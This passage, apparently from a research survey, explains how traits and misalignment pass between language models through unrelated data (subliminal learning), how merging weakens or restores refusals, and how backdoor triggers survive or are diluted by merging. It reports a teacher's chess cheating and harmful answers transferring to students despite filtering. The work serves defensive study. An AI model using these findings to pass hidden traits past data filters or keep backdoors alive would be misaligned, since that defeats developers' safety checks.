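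The vectors also worked in other models descended from the same Llama model. A model playing Beethoven rose from 2.4 to 3.9 on extraversion. Vectors made from English dialogues raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44 in a Korean model and from 2.25 to 3.75 in a Chinese one, while the low-extraversion vector lowered these scores by less than 0.2. The Beethoven and Korean merges scaled the personality vector to 1.4 times its normal strength and the host's own fine-tuning to 0.6 times. The tests show that a trait can move between related models, but not that it would remain strong in an ordinary merge.

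### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that filtering the training data can fail to keep unwanted behaviour out of a distilled model, even though distillation copies no weights. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

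It worked mainly when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the original explanation was that imitating the teacher on any data moves such a student in the teacher's direction. A simplified calculation shows how. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + τ, and let g list how strongly the output on a number sequence responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·τ. One training step of size η to reduce the squared error changes the student's weights by

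δ = η·(g·τ)·g, so that τ·δ = η·(g·τ)².

A square is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher overall. For example, if g = (2, 1), τ = (0.3, 0.4) and η = 0.1, then g·τ is 1 and δ is (0.2, 0.1). If the second weight controls the preference for owls, learning about numbers has moved that weight a quarter of the way to the teacher's value. In a student from a different starting model, the second weight probably has another role. Task vectors fail to transfer between unrelated base models for the same reason.

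According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. The direction also affects which numbers the teacher writes, but that effect is specific to the model. Directions taken from OLMo, for instance, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

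The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its usual system prompt, but in only 12.9% without one. Transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so the effect does not always require LoRA.

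### How much the starting model matters

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting model. They trained many students on numbers and counted how many preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column shows the median rise, in percentage points, in those students' probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
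|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer does not require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

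The gap between same-model and different-model students can disappear when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as in FuseLLM. In Tang and colleagues' tests of this kind, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students of the same model had no consistent advantage. The text mentioned no animals, but much of this transfer came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which filtering the text does not remove.

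More complex traits can also pass between models with the same base. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In a third test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that a preference learned from numbers can change an image generator's pictures when the student processes the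 generator's text prompts. They also developed a way to identify such a preference from the student's weights, which could help when the training data look harmless.

Misalignment can spread in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used misaligned Llama teachers that gave harmful answers to 83.3% of test questions. The students started from the original model, which gave harmful answers to 6.7%, and trained on harmless prompts. Their rate rose to 57.6% when they imitated the teachers' filtered answers, and to 67.2% when they wrote the answers themselves and the teachers only scored each token. With mathematics problems as prompts, both methods produced rates of about 25%.

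In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, the group removed every misaligned answer the student wrote before the student could learn from it. With the same number of passes over the prompts, the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

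## Using merging to restore safety tuning

Although merging can weaken a model's refusals, it can also restore them. Fine-tuning often makes a safety-tuned model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when all the training examples are harmless. A developer can repair such a model by combining it with weights that still contain the safety tuning, usually without further training on the new task. The published repairs greatly reduce harmful responses to fixed lists of requests. They vary in how much of the new skill they lose, and only one of those described here has undergone adaptive tests.

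### Averaging with the original host

The simplest repair comes from Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They averaged each fine-tuned model with the safety-tuned host it started from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_host + λ·θ_fine-tuned.

Because the fine-tuning started from the host, the safety change stays at full strength and only the fine-tuning change shrinks. The fine-tuning change contains both the new skill and whatever damaged the refusals, so the repair works if shrinking it weakens the damage more than the skill. RETAIN used the same calculation to preserve a robot's older skills.

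The group fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks each. They chose λ using the skill score on held-out examples, so the method needs no safety data. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B in percent. They measured harmful responses on 330 requests.

| Task | Skill: host | Skill: fine-tuned | Skill: averaged | Harmful: host | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
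| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical dialogue | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Averaging improved on the fine-tuned model's skill in nine of twelve cases across the three models. It only partly restored safety, since the averaged Llama models still gave harmful responses two to five times as often as the host.

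Choosing λ based only on skill can also produce an unsafe mixture. The medical model's harmful response rate was 24.3% after merging with SLERP and 4.1% after plain averaging. For models this closely related, the two methods give nearly identical weights at the same λ, so the gap probably comes from different choices of λ.

### Adding a safety change

Many specialist models started from a base model without safety tuning, so averaging them with their starting point would restore nothing. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, instead borrowed the safety change from a sibling, a safety-tuned model with the same base. Their method, MergeAlign, adds both task vectors to the base at full strength:

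θ_new = θ_base + τ_specialist + τ_safety-tuned.

Both changes start from the base, so adding the skill doesn't subtract any of the safety tuning. The group tested the method on medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the sibling. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for harmful responses are based on 659 test prompts.

| Model | Medical score | Harmful, medical | Financial score | Harmful, financial |
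|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 70.3 | 74.5 | 47.1 |
| Safety-tuned sibling | 58.1 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 1.2 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 1.7 | 74.1 | 2.1 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 7.7 | 73.2 | 7.6 |
| Specialist with LoRA safety training | 59.8 | 54.2 | 74.1 | 50.4 |

The financial average stayed stable, but scores on individual tasks changed a lot. Accuracy on questions about financial conversations fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, and the score for finding names in financial text fell from 63.6% to 58.2%. A gain of almost nine points in judging the tone of financial statements offset most of these losses.

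MergeAlign needs no examples, but it does need a model fine-tuned from the same base that reliably refuses harmful requests. The main tests used only one such model. MergeAlign also worked with a Qwen2.5 programming model, but when Thakkar and colleagues tried it on a mathematics model, both safety and mathematical skill got worse. They suspect that reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

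RESTA obtains the safety change in another way. Its developer trains a copy of the host on harmful examples, then subtracts what the copy learned from the fine-tuned model:

θ_new = θ_fine-tuned − α·(θ_harmful − θ_host).

One way to restore safety is to subtract the weight change that makes a model unsafe, which is the negation operation from task arithmetic. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) reported in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* that this lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 12.2% in Llama-2 models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 22.2% to 4.3% in fully fine-tuned ones. The method requires the developer to create a deliberately unsafe model, using harmful questions with compliant answers.

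### Repairing only the layers that drifted

The repairs so far treat every layer alike. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tried to preserve more of the skill by changing only the layers where fine-tuning had moved away from the safety tuning. The method takes three steps for each layer:

1. Subtract the base's weights from the safety-tuned host's to get the safety change V.
2. Measure how much of the fine-tuning change ΔW lies in the directions that V uses: ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = V·Vᵀ/‖V‖.
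3. If ρ is below a threshold of about 0.7, replace ΔW with α·ΔW + (1 − α)·ΔW_safe. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

ΔW_safe comes from a second adapter trained on 100 to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. The best values of α were about 0.7 to 0.8, so even a repaired layer kept most of its fine-tuning.

Suppose a layer has two outputs and safety tuning changed only the first. For a fine-tuning change of (3, 4), the part in the safety direction is (3, 0) and ρ is 0.6, so the method repairs the layer. For a change of (4, 3), ρ is 0.8, so the method leaves the layer as it is.

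However, a change of (−4, −3) also gives 0.8, because the formula ignores the sign of the change. A layer in which fine-tuning exactly reversed the safety tuning would therefore pass the test. An opposed change can score as high as a helpful one, although Djuhera and colleagues describe low scores as a sign that a change is perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction. Ignoring the sign may have mattered little in their experiments, which used only harmless training data, but it would matter if someone had trained the donor to refuse less.

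The group compared several methods for restoring safety tuning, testing them on adapters for school mathematics and medical research questions. The table shows average percentages across four host models from the Llama and Qwen families.

| Model | Mathematics | Medical questions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original host | 52.4 | 69.1 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 63.2 | 77.5 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned with safety examples mixed in | 63.5 | 77.2 | 12.0 |
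| RESTA | 54.0 | 70.7 | 13.4 |
| Merged with the host | 59.5 | 74.5 | 14.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 64.1 | 77.9 | 16.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 64.2 | 77.8 | 8.9 |

SafeLoRA, an earlier method, applies a similar layer test but projects the failing layers onto the safety directions instead of mixing in a safe adapter. SafeMERGE had the lowest harmful response rate, below even that of the original hosts, which is possible because the safe adapter adds new safety training as well as restoring the old. Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the original fine-tuning gave nearly the same skill and brought harmful responses back to the hosts' level, but a developer who already has a fine-tuned model would have to train it again.

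Two of the comparisons may be unfair to the older methods. RESTA's original harmful data were unavailable, so the group used other collections. For merging with the host, their published formula adds half of the host's weights to the fine-tuned model, whereas Farn and colleagues average the two models. Taken literally, the formula would make nearly every weight about 50% larger. The code may rescale the result, but this comparison is weak evidence against Farn's method.

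SafeMERGE repaired 28 or 29 of the 64 possible adapter layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Repairing only eight layers substantially reduced harmful responses.

### Keeping safety weights and skill weights apart

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, work with single weights instead of layers. Their method measures how important each weight is to a task by multiplying the weight by the sensitivity of the loss to it, then averaging the size of the result over example questions and answers. A task can claim a weight only if that weight ranks among the most important in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If two tasks claim the same weight, neither gets it. The merged change is

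τ_merged = Σ λₖ · mₖ ⊙ τₖ,

where the mask mₖ contains a 1 for every weight that only task k claims.

For example, suppose weights 1 and 2 are important for safety, and weights 2 and 3 are important for mathematics. The merged model takes weight 1 from the safety-tuned model and weight 3 from the mathematics model, and resets weight 2 to its base value. The method therefore removes both changes wherever the two sets overlap, rather than giving safety priority. The group found substantial overlap between safety weights and skill weights, especially in attention layers.

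This can be costly. The table shows percentages for merges of a safety-tuned host with a mathematics expert.

| Model | Llama-3-8B: harmful | Llama-3-8B: mathematics | Mistral-7B: harmful | Mistral-7B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned host | 21.5 | 81.1 | 54.8 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics expert | 42.0 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 49.9 | 16.0 | 50.3 |

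According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves 95% of performance, but the Llama merge scored about 30 points below both parents in school mathematics. The Mistral merge scored the same as a host with no special mathematics training, so it gained nothing from the expert on this test. On harder problems it kept some of the benefit, scoring 14.2%, compared with 9.7% for the host and 27.3% for the expert.

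When the group kept the contested weights for both tasks, the Mistral merge reached 72.9% in mathematics but gave harmful responses to 63.0% of requests. Separating the weights restored the refusals but removed most of the mathematical ability. It is also unclear why the merged model is so much safer than either parent. The group warns that a merged model that can no longer follow instructions well can look safe because it answers nothing properly, and this may partly explain the result here.

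### Projecting a donor away from safety directions

SubSafe-Merge, which Ma, Shi and colleagues proposed alongside SkillSafe-Bench, acts on the donor before merging. It starts from a public copy of the host whose makers removed its refusals. In each layer, the main directions of difference between the host and this copy form a table U. The method deletes the part of the donor's task vector that lies in those directions:

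θ_new = θ_host + λ·(τ − U·Uᵀ·τ).

If U is the single direction (1, 0) and the donor's change is (0.6, 0.2), removing the part along U leaves (0, 0.2). The developer needs the copy without refusals, but doesn't need harmful examples or any training.

To check that the directions matter, the group deleted the main one from Qwen's own weights. Its harmful response rate rose from 20% to 64%, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. They then merged uncensored donors into three hosts at λ = 0.6, with these results in percent:

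| Host | Static: host | Static: plain merge | Static: repaired | Adaptive: host | Adaptive: plain merge | Adaptive: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 46.0 | 18.2 | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 22 | 34 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 50 | 68 | 66 |

Mathematics scores stayed within two points of the plain merge, but this is weak evidence that the repair preserves a donor's skills. About 99% of the donor's change, measured by squared length, lay in the deleted directions, so the repair removed nearly all of it and left almost the original host. A harder test would use a donor that combines a useful skill with weakened refusals. Harmless donors for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law had only about 0.1% of their change in these directions, so the method would barely change them.

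The directions also depend on how someone removed the refusals. The group measured six public uncensored versions of Qwen, five of which complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests. Of those five, only one, made with the same recipe as the reference copy, had almost all of its weight change in the deleted directions. Merging in a donor with 32% of its change in those directions raised the harmful response rate to 62%, and the repair lowered it only to 42%. For a donor that had lost its refusals through ordinary training and had 0.1% of its change in those directions, the repair lowered the rate from 47% to 45%.

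Ma, Shi and colleagues report that SubSafe-Merge and SafeMERGE performed about equally well in a direct comparison. But their version of SafeMERGE deletes layers whose changes lie mostly inside the safety directions, while the method Djuhera and colleagues published repairs layers whose changes lie mostly outside them. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well the published method performs.

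### What the repairs need and how they were tested

| Repair | What the developer needs besides the model to be repaired | Largest model tested | Adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with the host | The original host and held-out task examples | 9B | No |
| MergeAlign | The base and a safety-tuned sibling | 8B | No |
| SafeMERGE | The base, the host and 100 to 2,500 safety examples | 8B | No |
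| LED-Merging | The base, a safety-tuned model, and examples for safety and each skill | 13B | No |
| SubSafe-Merge | The host and a copy with its refusals removed | 8B | Yes |

Farn's and Djuhera's groups both say they left out adaptive tests because they were studying the damage from harmless fine-tuning. That scope is reasonable, but a developer can't conclude from their results that a repaired model would resist someone who rewords a request. As the SkillSafe-Bench results showed, models with similar static scores can differ widely on adaptive tests.

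A repair that moves weights back towards the host is also limited, because it can at best restore the host's robustness. SubSafe-Merge gives the clearest evidence of this. The Qwen host, before any merge, and the repaired merge both complied with 76% of reworded requests. The automated search succeeded less often against the repaired Qwen model than against the host (36% compared with 48%), but the researchers warn against treating this as added protection, because only 50 requests were involved and the reworded requests showed no such gain.

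New safety training can in principle make a model safer than its host. SafeMERGE's second adapter lowered harmful response rates on static tests below the host's, but it is unknown whether the adapter also helps against adaptive tests.

### What a stronger refusal can overwrite

A merge that restores refusals can still damage other safety skills. In the Gemma experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, merging a refusal expert with a harm-grading expert kept most of the refusals but cut grading accuracy from 77.0% to at most 12.9%.

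The two changes were nearly perpendicular, but the refusal change was four to five times as large. This size difference helps explain the results for TIES, but it explains less about plain averaging, which halves both changes and leaves their directions intact. The refusal change may have been larger than refusal required, or its size may have led it to disturb internal signals that grading relies on. Testing the grading change by itself at half strength would show how much of the loss in grading comes from the halving.

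Guessing among four equally common grades would be right about 25% of the time. A score of 12.9% therefore suggests that the merged models often failed to give a valid grade, perhaps because they refused or answered the request instead.

The group also searched for the smallest set of attention heads that each model needed. The grading expert needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusal expert 63, with 46 in common. The model merged by plain averaging still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal expert needed, but just 13 of the 30 that only the grading expert needed. Every merged model still needed about half or more of the grading expert's heads, yet graded badly, so the location of the heads a skill depends on is a poor guide to whether the skill survives merging.

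Retraining the refusal expert on as little data as the grading expert, about 9,000 examples, made large changes to its weights about 40 times rarer. The full results of that rerun, in percent, were:

| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading expert | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| New refusal expert | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Plain average or SLERP | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
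| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

The rerun can't isolate the effect of size, because the new refusal expert also refused fewer harmful requests, 77% compared with 88% before. A cleaner test would keep both original experts and rescale their changes to the same length, as Zhou and Rodolà did with misaligned adapters. Choudhary and colleagues leave this for future work. They also suggest testing LED-Merging on the same pair, since it is meant to prevent one change from overwriting another.

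The main tests of the five repairs count harmful responses and measure ordinary skills, so they would not detect the loss of a subtler safety skill, such as judging how urgent or dangerous a medical request is. MergeAlign and SafeMERGE both add changes that promote refusal, so a developer using them should separately test such judgements and the model's willingness to answer harmless requests.

### Diluting hidden triggers

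Some donor models contain a hidden trigger, or backdoor. They behave normally until their input includes a particular pattern, and then produce an output an attacker chose. Ordinary safety tests miss the backdoor because the test prompts don't contain the pattern.

Merging can weaken a trigger's effect by diluting the weight change that responds to it. If one of K models has such a change, averaging all K leaves it at 1/K of its strength. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora et al., 2024) tested this on a model that classifies film reviews. Merging a compromised model with a clean one reduced the trigger's success rate by up to 65%. Merging several compromised models worked better, presumably because each had a different trigger and diluted the others. By the same algebra, a trigger that all the models shared would stay at full strength.

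Dilution does not reliably disable backdoor triggers. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of image generators in equal shares, with one or both models in each pair compromised. In 10 of 14 cases, the triggers never worked after the merge. In three others, all involving a type of trigger designed to survive merging, they still worked 48% to 100% of the time. In the last case, they worked 0.2% of the time. A user who merges an unfamiliar donor model can't tell whether a trigger still works, because testing a trigger requires knowing what it is.

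The group's remedy does not require that knowledge. It disturbs clean images in several standard ways and gives each block of each donor a suspicion score a between 0 and 1, based on how strongly and consistently the block reacts. It then lowers the block's share in the merge from α to

α·(1 − η·a),

and fills the gap with weights from a trusted model that all the donors started from. The strength η is the largest of five settings that raises the error on clean images by no more than 2%. A separate limit caps how far any block's shares can move.

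With this method, Zhang and colleagues saw no trigger succeed in any of the 14 cases, in 768 or 3,072 generated images per condition. They had tuned the method on two of the four cases with the merge-resistant type of trigger, so the results for that type come partly from cases used for tuning. The method also requires a trusted starting model, and some of the merged face generators produced poor-quality images.
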